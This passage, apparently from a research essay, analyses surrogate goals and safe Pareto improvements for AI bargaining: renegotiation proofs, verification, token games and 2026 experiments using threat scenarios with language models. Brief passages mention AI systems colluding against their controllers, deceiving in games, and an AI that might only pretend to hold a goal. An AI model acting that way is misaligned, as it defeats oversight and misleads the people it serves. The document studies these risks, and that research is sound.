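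But an agent may hold out over a small difference now because it expects to bargain again. Kovarik considers it quite likely that some agents would refuse an SPI that is good for them so that others offer a better one next time. The proof doesn't address this, because DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents bargain once. They also assume that agents know each other's payoffs, though they suggest that an extension to private information should be possible. They point out that if one agent moves first, its decision whether to renegotiate could reveal private information to the other. An agent that feared a fight might then hide its willingness to renegotiate to avoid looking weak.

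### Timing, beliefs and verification

The results also assume that agents commit independently of one another. This matters in the caravan game, where bandits who could visibly commit first would refuse the SPI. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work the main argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitments, but he still wants to check this more precisely. An agent might announce its commitment early to influence what others do. More speculatively, advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself.

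One argument for assuming that nobody punishes renegotiation is that if A offers a fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder against SPI users, B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so A shouldn't expect B to do it. This argument holds if B bases its demands on a close study of A's program. But B may prefer not to rely on such details, because A could have designed them to exploit B. B might instead base its demands on something cruder, such as whether A uses SPIs at all. If B doesn't use SPIs itself, it might then demand more from every agent that does.

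The published algorithm also has a flaw. It offers the fallback to any agent that uses the same general kind of renegotiation, even one that has become more aggressive because of the offer, so a counterpart risks little by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would solve this, but he has not formally confirmed that it works. He credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out the flaw.

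Finally, agents must be able to verify how another agent's program would have responded to programs it never encountered. Surrogate goals may require less verification, because if developers give an AI a surrogate goal and leave all the bargaining to it, others might need to verify only that its goals have changed. DiGiovanni treats this as an open question.

### Two tests for raised demands

An agent that worries about others exploiting an SPI can refuse to join unless its joining gives the others no reason to demand more. DiGiovanni offers two candidate definitions of this condition. An agent satisfies participation independence if its demands are the same as if the other party had not joined the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if its demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that the other party would not join.

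An AI can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose it demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. Its demand depends on what it expects the other side to decide, not on the actual decision. Similarly, the merchant who expects unarmed bandits orders his caravan to resist everyone, armed or not, but would have told it to give in if he had known the bandits would be armed.

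The payoffs for A and B in the earlier table show why an agent might insist on either definition. Suppose A expects an SPI and demands 60 whatever B does. B gets 32 on average if it joins and 12 if it refuses, so it should join. This is the argument for participation independence, since joining doesn't worsen B's bargaining position as long as A's demand doesn't depend on B's decision. But B would have got 35 if A had expected it to refuse and had demanded only 50. That is why B had committed never to join an SPI with such an agent in the earlier example of lock-out.

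DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider the property important. One advantage he sees is that it limits the damage when the other party doesn't use SPIs. If A still demands 50, the chance of a real conflict stays at 10%, whereas it rises to 20% if A demands 60 because it wrongly expected B to join.

Foreknowledge independence is also harder to achieve. Participation independence holds automatically for the basic renegotiation programs in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, because the agents choose their programs independently and the renegotiation clause does not change their demands. Foreknowledge independence requires knowing what an AI would have demanded if it had expected no SPI, which is close to the hypothetical that Kovarik could not resolve. If the AI's developers also expected the SPI during training, their decisions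 may have raised its demands too. Adopting a surrogate goal before making any demands would help, but would not undo the effects of earlier training.

### What this means for priority

The harm from raised demands depends on how reliably the SPI holds when bargaining fails. In the example, A's higher demand doubles the chance that bargaining fails, from 10% to 20%. If the SPI holds in 70% of those cases, the chance of a real conflict is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, still less than the original 10%. If it holds in only 40% of them, the chance is 12%, so the SPI has made real conflict more likely. More generally, if an SPI makes failed bargains k times as common, it has to hold in more than 1 − 1/k of them to reduce real conflict. That means more than half of them when k is 2 and more than 90% when k is 10.

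Someone who mainly wants to prevent terrible outcomes can therefore accept a fair amount of harder bargaining. They care little whether B gets 32 or 35 if the alternative is a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic war. But B does care, and if B refuses to join for that reason, the SPI can't prevent the war. So an unfair shift in bargaining power is a problem even for people who don't care which AI gets the resource.

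These open questions are worth researching because the answers would change what developers should do. If participation independence is enough, developers might be able to wait until fairly late to add SPIs to whatever bargaining strategy an AI already has. If foreknowledge independence is necessary, they may have to decide much earlier which bargaining decisions to leave to a system that already has a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni considers it a priority to find out which properties are needed and how AI would have to be developed to achieve them.

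But the open questions also make it doubtful that the research will be ready in time. Kovarik set out his objection in 2021, and Oesterheld replied that the problem was already familiar. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved results about renegotiation for agents that commit independently and can read each other's programs. Two years later, DiGiovanni was not highly confident that he would keep his formal versions of the two independence properties. At that pace, developers may make the relevant decisions before anyone can tell them which property they need. More researchers could speed this up, but a new researcher would probably do more good by working out whether foreknowledge independence is necessary than by extending the proofs for agents that can read each other's programs perfectly.

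## Transparency: what the other side must be able to verify

In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton sum up the result on renegotiation by saying that agents who are "sufficiently transparent to each other" each have reason to avoid a catastrophic failure of bargaining. How much transparency is sufficient depends on what the other side has to check. A threatener deciding whether to threaten Alice's life or her platinum sphere may want to know that she really has the surrogate goal, that she cares about it as much as her life, and that she bargains no harder than she would without it.

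### Existence, weight and unchanged demands

Outsiders learn what an agent values mainly by watching what it does. Someone who takes care every day not to die gives strong evidence of valuing survival. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a good surrogate goal produces no such evidence, because it is meant not to affect the agent's other activities. If Alice's surrogate goal is to prevent platinum spheres, she never has to act on it, so her behaviour looks the same whether or not she has the goal. She could spend money on preventing spheres to prove that she has it, but that would waste resources she wants for other things. Baumann would prefer AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

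Even modest doubt about whether a surrogate goal is genuine can stop it from working. In the earlier worked example, the original threat was worth 14 to the threatener. Suppose the threatener loses 5 instead of 10 by executing the surrogate threat, and thinks the target either has the goal and concedes 80% of the time, or is bluffing and never concedes to a surrogate threat. The surrogate threat is then worth 15 if the goal is genuine and −5 if it is a bluff. The threatener prefers it only when at least 95% sure that the goal is genuine. If the threatener lost nothing by executing it, the threshold would still be 87.5%. The discount DiGiovanni suggests for imperfect credibility can therefore make up for small doubts but not large ones.

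The threatener must also be able to work out what the surrogate goal is. Baumann once considered letting Alice care about whichever surrogate goal she would choose after working out all the details. This would spare her designers a hard problem, but a threatener who couldn't identify the goal couldn't threaten it, and might go back to threatening her life.

How much weight an AI system gives the goal might be fairly easy to measure from its behaviour. A rival with a copy of the system could threaten it repeatedly in simulation and count how often it gives in. About 700 trials would estimate a concession rate of 80% to within roughly three percentage points. Nobody can do this with a person. But the copy has to behave as the system would in a real dispute, so it must either not recognise the test or not act differently because of it. The system also has good reason to refuse to share a copy,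 since the rival could use it to find out everything else the system would concede. A neutral inspector trusted by both sides could avoid this problem by running the trials and reporting only the rates.

Showing that demands have not changed is much harder. AI A from the earlier examples demands 60, but might have demanded only 50 if it had expected no SPI. B can read A's whole program and find an instruction to demand 60 whatever the other side does. That instruction looks the same whether A always wanted 60 or raised its demand because it expected conflict to be harmless. If the program took B's participation into account, B could run it with and without that input and compare the results. But A or its developers chose 60 earlier, and the program need not contain any trace of their reasons. To check those, B would have to reconstruct how A would have been built in a world without SPIs.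 So reading the program may be enough to verify participation independence, but not foreknowledge independence.

Weaker checks may be enough, however. Under DiGiovanni's idea of leaving all the bargaining to an AI with a surrogate goal, B might need to verify only the goal, because the AI would have its own reason to keep its demands moderate.

I find this argument persuasive for everything the AI decides after the handover, provided that developers can install such a goal. It doesn't cover what the developers did before the handover, such as testing ten candidate negotiators and keeping the toughest. The rival also has to check that the delegation is complete, because developers who can still overrule the AI don't share its aversion to the surrogate threat.

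### What the threatener keeps to itself

Even a perfectly transparent target may not know enough about the threatener to set the right weight on its surrogate goal. Take two threateners, X and Y, who would each lose 10 by executing the original threat, which is again worth 14 to them. X would lose 14 by executing the surrogate threat, and Y only 5. X will switch to the surrogate only if the target concedes to surrogate threats at least 82.4% of the time. For Y, the surrogate is as profitable as the original at a rate of 76%, and more profitable at any higher rate. If the target gives its surrogate goal enough weight to attract X, it therefore concedes to Y more often than necessary, while a weight that suits Y leaves X threatening the original goal. The target can't find out which one it faces by asking, since Y would claim to be X.

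*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this problem, starting with an ordinary threat. The target can hand over an amount R. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat, in which case the target loses T. The threatener's payoff from carrying it out is θ, which only the threatener knows. Usually θ is negative, but it can be positive, for example when a reputation for ruthlessness outweighs the threatener's losses from carrying out the threat. The threatener goes ahead only if θ is at least zero, so the target gives in when R is less than T times the probability of that. With R at 20 and T at 100, the target gives in if it thinks the chance that the threat will be carried out is above 20%. If it thinks the chance is lower, it refuses, and the threatener sometimes carries out the threat.

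Baumann then adds a surrogate goal that everyone believes in. The threatener now has two private payoffs, θ_O from executing the original threat and θ_S from executing the surrogate one, and it picks the surrogate when θ_S is higher. If p is the probability that a threat ends in execution, the target gains

gain = p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O)

But a threatener that finds execution cheaper can hold out for more. Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution to work out how much the target hands over, and gets α(T − C)/2, where C is what execution costs the threatener and α, between 0 and 1, is the credibility of the threat. Each unit that the threatener saves on execution raises the concession by α/2, so on average the target loses

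loss = (α/2) × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)]

In his example, both payoffs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate payoff is higher on average by μ. A higher μ means the surrogate goal is better for the threatener. The table applies his formulas with invented values of 5% for p, 100 for T and 1 for α.

| μ | Share of threats aimed at the surrogate | Gain | Loss | Net benefit |
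|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8% | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.50 | 0.28 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 76% | 3.80 | 0.60 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 92% | 4.61 | 1.03 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 98% | 4.92 | 1.50 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 4.99 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

A surrogate goal that is neutral on average (μ = 0) attracts only half of the threats. To deflect most threats, the target must favor the average threatener, which departs from the ideal of threatener-neutrality. Baumann notes that a tiny concession would be enough if there were no private information.

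The right amount of generosity depends on the harm. If T were 10, the best surrogate goal in this model would attract about a fifth of the threats and leave the target barely better off, and Baumann concludes that a surrogate goal may not be worth having for some values. If T were 10,000, the best choice of μ would be about 4.75. More than 99.9% of threats would then go to the surrogate, and the bargaining loss of about 2.4 would be far smaller than the expected harm of 500 without the goal.

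The model probably understates the drawbacks of generosity, though, because it treats the number of threats as fixed and leaves out the new threateners that a more generous goal would attract.

If the target could see the threatener's costs, it could offer each threatener terms that were just good enough. So transparency matters in both directions, and here the threatener has reason to hide its costs. Baumann's first post on surrogate goals mentions a more hopeful possibility, in which threateners tell their targets how best to set up the goal in return for slightly better terms.

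### Promises that others can check afterwards

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, AAAI 2026) avoids most of these problems by using a different kind of commitment. In the desert example, each parliament had to prove that its commission really counted a clash of unarmed demands as −3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that this requires detailed insight into how the representative makes decisions, which seems unattainable when the decisions happen in people's heads. Their promises are instead ex post verifiable, meaning that anyone watching the game can detect a breach. An observer could tell if a country broke a promise not to raise an army, but not if it broke a promise to dread something. Enforcement through courts and reputation works only when somebody can detect a breach, so these promises also suit existing means of enforcement.

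The main device is the token game. The players first promise to act on its result in the real game, then secretly write down their moves and reveal them at the same time.

Their later paper gives an example based on Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, in which each driver loses 9 in a crash. This time the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose this, because swerving is better whatever the first driver does. But 8 is more than the total of 6 that the drivers can otherwise share, and they can divide it if the second driver promises to concede in return for payment.

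| Moves written down | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs with the token game | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

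Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so 1 becomes 3, −9 becomes −2 and 5 stays the same. This change of scale gives neither driver a reason to play differently. In both ordinary Chicken and the token game, a driver does best to dare if the chance that the other will dare is below one in six. Whatever the drivers would have done, they end up at least as well off. An observer needs to see only the slips of paper, the lottery, the driving and the payments.

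However, if both write "dare", they must still crash five times in twelve, because the payoff must average −2 for the two games to match. In another example from the first paper, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice, and a substantial chance of war remains when both would have sent their navies. This is a serious drawback for anyone whose main concern is avoiding disaster. A surrogate goal removes all of the original harm from an executed threat, but it requires others to have insight into the target's mind. A token game requires much less insight but may remove only part of the harm.

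The drivers could avoid the crash by both swerving and then each destroying 5 units of value, which also leaves each with −2. In the later paper, the ability to destroy value like this, or burn utility, mainly makes SPIs possible in more games. For preventing s-risks, it might be more useful for replacing a disaster with a fine.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* also considers players who can prove what they would have done by default. For example, a player might have planned to copy a public figure or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. If all the players can prove their defaults, they have an SPI whenever the game could end in a wasteful outcome, since they can promise to replace that outcome with a better one. An AI might prove its default by depositing a copy of its negotiator with a third party and letting the copy's choice count as the default. The deposit would show what the negotiator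 would have demanded, but not whether its developers had already made it tougher because they expected an SPI.

### How often the methods work, and who enforces them

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared the methods on two-player games with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. They generated 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player. The table gives the share of games in which each method found an SPI.

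| Method | Games with an SPI | What someone must check or enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | The agreed actions |
| New instructions for representatives | 6.4% | The goals the representatives act on |
| Token game | 9.0% | The written moves, any lottery and the resulting actions |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | The same, and the destruction of the promised amounts |
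| Token game with payments | 46.3% | The same, and the payments between players |

Plain token games do only slightly better than agreeing on one outcome that beats everything else, and burning adds little. Payments make a large difference, though a smaller one than it appears from the table. In 33% of all games, the only SPIs that payments make possible benefit one player and leave the other no better or worse off. With payments, both players can gain in about 13% of games, compared with 8% for plain token games. Payments also make the players more likely to disagree about which SPI to choose. When both could gain from new instructions for their representatives, they nearly always preferred the same SPI, but with token games and payments they preferred different ones in more than three-fifths of the cases where both could gain.

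These percentages are weak evidence of how often AI systems could use an SPI in a real dispute, because random payoffs don't resemble threats and few of the games contain anything like a catastrophe. The comparison does show how much depends on enforcement, since the method that works most often also needs someone to make the players pay.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld go further by adding an outside bettor. In ordinary Chicken without the option to concede, the drivers have 6 to share unless they crash, in which case the total is −18. They can promise never to crash and, if both write "dare", to pay 24 to whoever holds a certain security. Each driver then gets −9, as in a real crash, but nobody is hurt. They sell the security beforehand and split the price. A bettor who thinks each driver will dare one time in six expects the security to pay out one time in 36 and should offer up to two-thirds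 of a unit for it. In theory this works in nearly every game, apart from those in which the players' total payoff is always the same and they cannot increase it.

Under this scheme, the players must not commit to a strategy before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to be reckless. The bettor must have no influence over how they play, and the price should stay hidden until after they play so that it doesn't affect what they expect of each other.

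Outside bettors may also solve an enforcement problem that the other methods leave open. Once both drivers have written "dare", they would rather split the 8 evenly than go through with the crash or burn the money as promised. If they expected to do that, both would always write "dare" and get 4 each, and a driver who was confident of getting 5 would never have agreed to that. So someone has to hold them to their promise, and a bettor with 24 to collect would have a strong incentive to do so.

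Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer unlimited utility to each other without loss. But if the original outcome is a devastating war, an AI may not own enough to pay a fine that hurts as much. The parties may also doubt that others will pay. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) proposes transfers in small, publicly visible steps, each of which needs everyone's consent. This limits what a player risks at each step, much as gradual disarmament prevents countries from exploiting a sudden weakness, but every transfer still has to be binding.

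Courts can make companies pay, and would probably do the same for AI systems that trade on companies' behalf. In the conflicts that worry s-risk researchers, the parties may be too powerful for any court to compel. An authority that could force such a system to hand over what it would have lost in a war could perhaps also forbid the war. Without such an authority, the systems would have to rely on reputation, which works only if they expect to deal with each other, or with onlookers, for a long time.

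### Whether AI systems could read each other

AI systems that can inspect one another may not need courts to enforce their commitments. Sauerberg based a seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation on the expectation that advanced AI might have many new ways to make and enforce credible commitments.

A little evidence from simple programs suggests that inspection helps. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes experiments in which players choose programs to act for them, and the programs have partial information about their opponents' programs. More transparency led to more cooperation. The paper predicts the same for the most advanced language models, but its experiments used toy programs, and it states that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

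Transparency doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews earlier work and notes that games can have unstable or counterintuitive results even when the agents can read each other's code in full. Language models in such games have both cooperated and deceived.

Neural networks are much harder to read than the programs in these experiments. A developer can inspect every parameter of its model and read the model's written reasoning, but can't yet use either to reliably determine the model's goals. A rival would normally see less than the developer does, and couldn't rule out that the developer had staged the evidence. If developers can't confidently establish their own models' goals, it will be hard to verify a surrogate goal with the 95% certainty in the example above.

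*Giving AIs safe motivations* describes several ways this could improve. Researchers could learn to interpret the networks, replace them with a kind of AI that is easier to understand, or build more transparent agents out of black-box parts. The last approach seems the most promising for bargaining in the near term. A company could let an opaque model advise on strategy but put the final commitments in a short, ordinary program that a rival can audit. The rival could then verify a renegotiation clause or a promise to abide by a token game without understanding the model. But the rival still couldn't tell whether the model had recommended tougher demands because it expected the clause.

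However, developers may not want their systems to be able to read each other too easily. The 2026 paper on open-source game theory also calls the cooperation it found "collusion", because AI systems that can read each other might work together against the people meant to control them. It argues that if the effect carries over to large models, developers will have to consider what their systems can learn about each other. They might respond by restricting the mutual inspection that surrogate goals and renegotiation rely on.

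Funders of SPI research have reason to favour designs that need little insight into an AI's mind, at least until interpretability improves. AI companies already have many other reasons to care about interpretability, so the few people who work on SPIs can add little to it directly. They could instead work out the shortest list of facts that a rival would have to verify for each design. Nobody else has much reason to draw up that list, and developers could use it to determine whether they could ever prove they had installed a surrogate goal.

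## Coherence: whether AI systems respond to threats consistently enough

Concession equivalence requires a target to give in to surrogate threats as often as to comparable original threats. Even if a rival could measure both rates perfectly for an AI, it might find that they differ. A language model, for example, might respond differently to two descriptions of what should count as the same threat, without any intent to deceive.

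The AI doesn't have to respond predictably to each threat. In the earlier worked example, the target concedes 80% of the time. It could decide by rolling dice, as long as the odds of conceding are the same for both kinds of threat.

### How much inconsistency the design can tolerate

In that example, the threatener demands 20 and loses 10 by executing the threat, so the original threat is worth 14 to it. If the target concedes to surrogate threats at a rate q, and executing one costs the threatener c, the surrogate threat is worth 20q − (1 − q)c. It is as attractive as the original when

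c = (20q − 14) / (1 − q)

| Concession rate for surrogate threats | Highest cost at which the surrogate is as attractive as the original |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 |
| 0.79 | 8.6 |
| 0.77 | 6.1 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 0.73 | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 0 |

With a shortfall of three percentage points, the threatener would switch only if it lost no more than about 6.1, instead of 10, by carrying out the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni expresses such discounts as the ratio between the two losses, which is about 1.6 here. At a rate of 0.70, the threatener would switch only if it lost nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat, and below that rate, only if it gained something.

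A margin of ten points may seem comfortable, but it depends on the numbers. Let p be the concession rate for original threats, C the threatener's cost of executing one and D the size of its demand. Even a surrogate threat that costs nothing to execute is attractive enough only if

p − q ≤ (1 − p) × C / D

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 10/20, or ten percentage points. If the target conceded to original threats 95% of the time, the margin would be only 2.5 points. If it conceded 80% of the time but the demand was 200 instead of 20, the margin would be one point. So there is least room for inconsistency when a threat takes few resources to carry out and extracts a lot. An AI that threatened to cause immense suffering using a small part of its resources would be making this kind of threat.

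A threatener that can choose its wording may still prefer to threaten the original goal, even if the target concedes equally often on average to both kinds of threat. Suppose the target's concession rate varies with the wording, from 0.75 to 0.85 for original threats and from 0.78 to 0.82 for surrogate ones, with both averaging 0.80. A threatener that can rehearse against a copy of the target will find the best wording of each. The original threat is then worth 15.5 to the threatener and the surrogate only 14.6, so it threatens the original goal. To prevent this, the threatener would have to lose no more than 5 from carrying out the surrogate threat.

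### The first experiments

In April 2026, five researchers published what they believed to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. Several of them had helped develop the theory, and CLR paid for part of the work. The researchers wanted a language model to react to a threatener burning its own money as it would if the threatener spent the same amount on harming the model's user.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 threat scenarios, then reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its directory. In the original version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would waste its money on something irrelevant,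 such as baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to recommend whether to give in, and the team sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it recommended giving in.

Preliminary tests found two difficulties. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which makes matching trivial because both rates of giving in are zero. Others, including some strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

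The team's explanation is that pointless threats are probably rare in the text models learn from. If someone in a story threatens to bake very salty bread unless they are paid, the target usually has some reason to mind the bread. A model that has learned this pattern would give in to almost any threat, so it would be very easy to extort and would pass a simple test of concession equivalence without having a surrogate goal.

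The experimenters therefore gave the models long instructions to act rationally and only for the user, to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore threats that do the user no harm. This produced varied behaviour to study, but the "default" concession rates in the experiments partly reflect the instructions. They don't measure how these models would have handled extortion without them.

### Four ways to implement a surrogate goal

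The simplest method was to give the model a prompt with an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to treat $1,000 of burned money exactly like $1,000 spent on hurting the user, and examples of what did and did not count as a surrogate threat.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on examples), using 69 scenarios and keeping 32 for testing. In the most successful version, they trained the model to respond to each surrogate threat as it had responded to the matching original threat. The training text never mentioned surrogate goals. Training on responses from GPT-4, a stronger model, worked less well than training on GPT-3.5's own.

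The other two methods use scaffolding, which is ordinary software that calls a model several times with different instructions. In the three-step method, the first call checks whether a text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money. If it does, the second call rewrites the text so that the threatener makes a more usual threat at the same cost. The final call decides what David should do based on the rewritten text, which doesn't mention ScamCo's threat to burn money. The last method is the same, except that the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

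A single correct answer in the prompt can't show a model how to behave, because the correct behaviour is a rate, such as giving in to a particular threat a quarter of the time. The rate also depends on how the same model responds to the original threat, so each model would need its own examples.

### Results and side effects

Fine-tuning produced the closest match between responses to surrogate and original threats. The three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt was much worse. This order was the same across the models tested. The version with fine-tuned rewriting also did better than the simple prompt.

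| Method | Match between surrogate and original threats | Change in behaviour where there is no threat | Scores on ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | A little over 5 points with written reasoning, more than 10 without | Much lower for Claude 3 Opus, unchanged for GPT-4 |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or no change |
| Three-step method | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | Little or no change |

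The middle column comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat. In 266, someone plans to burn it, for example as performance art, and in the other 950 it would burn by accident. A model with a well-designed surrogate goal should behave as before in all of them. The three-step method did best because it changes nothing unless it detects a threat. Fine-tuned models, which also received the simple prompt in this test, became noticeably more or less inclined to save the money. Baumann warned about this kind of interference with ordinary goals, and money burns much more often than a platinum sphere of an exact size appears.

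The team also checked for other side effects. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to original threats essentially unchanged and did not make models more likely to give in to pointless threats. The simple prompt changed how models responded to original threats, and its effect on responses to pointless threats varied by model. The prompt also made GPT-4 refuse far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. Claude 3 Opus's lower test scores seemed to come mostly from refusals too.

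Refusals also affected the three-step method, which produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because GPT-3.5 so often declined to rewrite threats.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment may be too small to detect the mismatches that matter. With 20 answers per scenario, two runs of an unchanged model that concedes 80% of the time will typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance. The team used a statistical correction that removes this noise on average. But if every scenario had a concession rate of 80%, I estimate that the corrected result for 101 scenarios would still be too uncertain to rule out a typical mismatch of six or seven points. In the worked example, with a seven-point shortfall, the surrogate threat can cost the threatener at most 2.2.

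The real uncertainty is smaller if, for many of the threats, the model gives in nearly always or almost never. Taking 200 answers per scenario instead of 20 would reduce the smallest mismatch the test could detect to about two points. This would take roughly 20,000 short answers for each model, method and type of threat, which a very small research group could collect.

### What a realistic test would add

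The most obvious limitation is the age of the models. The team used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and others of that generation, and did its fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before publication. No replication on newer models seems to have appeared by October 2026. The results are therefore better evidence that the methods can work at all than of how well a current system would do.

The tests also gave the models only two options. A real target might make a counteroffer, ask for more time or try to limit the damage. The team gives the example of a business that answers a negative advertising campaign with positive advertisements of its own. This response has no obvious equivalent when the threatener burns money, so it is unclear how the model should match its original behaviour. Threats that draw in other parties raise the same problem. David's neighbours might help him if the original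 threat were carried out, but not if the threatener burned banknotes instead. Someone would then have to decide whether the model should respond as though the neighbours had helped.

The threateners also didn't adapt to the model. The team built options to change a threatener's tone, for example to make a threat more subtle or aggressive, and to let it argue that the target should care about burned money. The published results include neither, so they leave open whether a threatener could find a wording that makes one type of threat more effective than the other, as in the example above where the average rates match. The team suggests that a better test would measure how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats and with original ones.

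Finally, advising David is very different from controlling his money. An AI agent that negotiates over many days has a long history to draw on, can use tools and sees the effects of its actions. Its behaviour may have little in common with the same model's answers to a short written scenario.

### Whether language models have stable preferences

More general research on models' preferences gives some reason for optimism about consistency. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* tested language models in standard economic games. GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded only weakly to incentives, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, followed its payoffs more consistently. Weak sensitivity to incentives is a serious problem for concession equivalence because the target has to account for how large, credible and damaging a threat is. If it ignores these details, its concession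 rates may match only by accident.

Developers can also train models to make more systematic choices. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes having a model play the same games as human subjects and fitting a utility function to its choices. The function can include motives such as self-interest, guilt or a dislike of inequality. Developers then choose the function they want the model to follow and use it to generate training examples. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* reports that training on even small sets of such examples changed how models behaved.

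With this approach, a developer might install a surrogate goal by adding burned money to the function as something bad. The function would then determine how to respond even in cases without an obvious equivalent, such as a counteroffer. But training a model to follow the function could also change its response to original threats. For example, a model that used to concede to original threats 80% of the time might now concede to both original and surrogate threats 60% of the time, which would make it a tougher bargainer. The fine-tuning in the 2026 experiments avoids this because it copies the model's existing behaviour, including any irrationality.

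Evidence from longer tasks is less encouraging. In experiments published in 2025, agents worked through contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) while different goals called for incompatible actions. All the agents drifted somewhat from the behaviour the experimenters used as a baseline. This is a problem for surrogate goals only if responses to surrogate and original threats diverge. If an AI concedes to both 90% of the time by the end of a long negotiation, the surrogate threat is still as attractive as the original. But nobody seems to have tested whether the two rates change together.

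There is also a deeper dispute about whether it makes sense to look for a model's real goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either by inferring goals from behaviour or by looking for them inside the model. If that is right, a threatener could never establish whether Alice's AI truly dreads the sphere. I think this is less damaging than it sounds, because a threatener choosing between two threats needs to predict how often each will succeed, and it's possible to measure how often the AI gives in to each without knowing its real goals.

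### CLR's tests of reasoning

CLR's evaluations address a different kind of consistency, which is whether models reason soundly about SPIs. For example, a model might refuse an SPI that it would accept if it understood the other party's incentives. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how he plans to run these tests, what he would do next and what he counts as an unambiguous failure. The code is in a private repository, to which he invites people who want to collaborate.

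CLR does not appear to have published failure rates, so the evidence is still mostly one or two examples and DiGiovanni's anecdotal impression, which is too vague to show how models compare or whether they are improving.

Good results on these tests would not establish concession equivalence either. A model could explain perfectly why its owner would benefit from treating burned money as harmful and still ignore an actual threat. Conversely, GPT-3.5 learned to match its responses from examples that never mentioned the idea. CLR's tests bear on whether an AI would choose to use an SPI or accidentally rule one out. The surrogate-goal experiments complement them by testing whether the AI would behave as required once somebody had chosen one.

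### Whether later systems will be more coherent

One could reply that these findings about language models don't matter much, since the AI systems capable of causing astronomical suffering will be far more coherent than GPT-4. The difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini fits this expectation. Developers also have an incentive to make their systems more coherent, because customers won't trust an agent with their money if it gives different answers to the same offer, and rivals will exploit an AI whose concessions depend on wording.

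I expect this to be broadly right about random inconsistency, but coherence alone doesn't produce a surrogate goal, and it may make the lack of one more obvious. An AI that consistently pursues David's original interests will refuse every surrogate threat, since burning ScamCo's money doesn't harm him. The muddled models that gave in to pointless threats were, in this narrow respect, closer to concession equivalence. Greater coherence helps only if the AI consistently pursues the combined goals, including the surrogate.

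The 2026 experiments are also a small reason not to assume that capability solves everything. The simple prompt badly affected the test scores of only one of two similarly capable models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4. The team concluded that general capability did not seem to be the deciding factor.

A more reflective system could also reconsider its goals. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* describes a future assistant that starts out helpful and honest, with no hidden aims. The danger is that its goals change as it tries to understand them better. A surrogate goal seems especially likely to be revised, since an aversion to burned banknotes looks like a mistake to anyone who doesn't know its purpose. An AI that knows the purpose might keep the goal for that reason, or might decide that pretending to have it would be enough.

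So expecting models to become more coherent mainly weakens the case for fixing the inconsistencies of particular models, which the next generation may not share. It has much less effect on the case for finding out which methods give matching responses and whether those methods still work as models improve. Repeating the 2026 tests on several generations of models would help answer both questions. The three-step method should be easy to repeat because it needs no access to a model's training.

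### Matching responses without a real goal

DiGiovanni observes that a suitable policy can replace new preferences, which makes the three-step method more than a temporary workaround. The method translates one kind of threat into another and lets the model respond as usual, without any preference about burned money.

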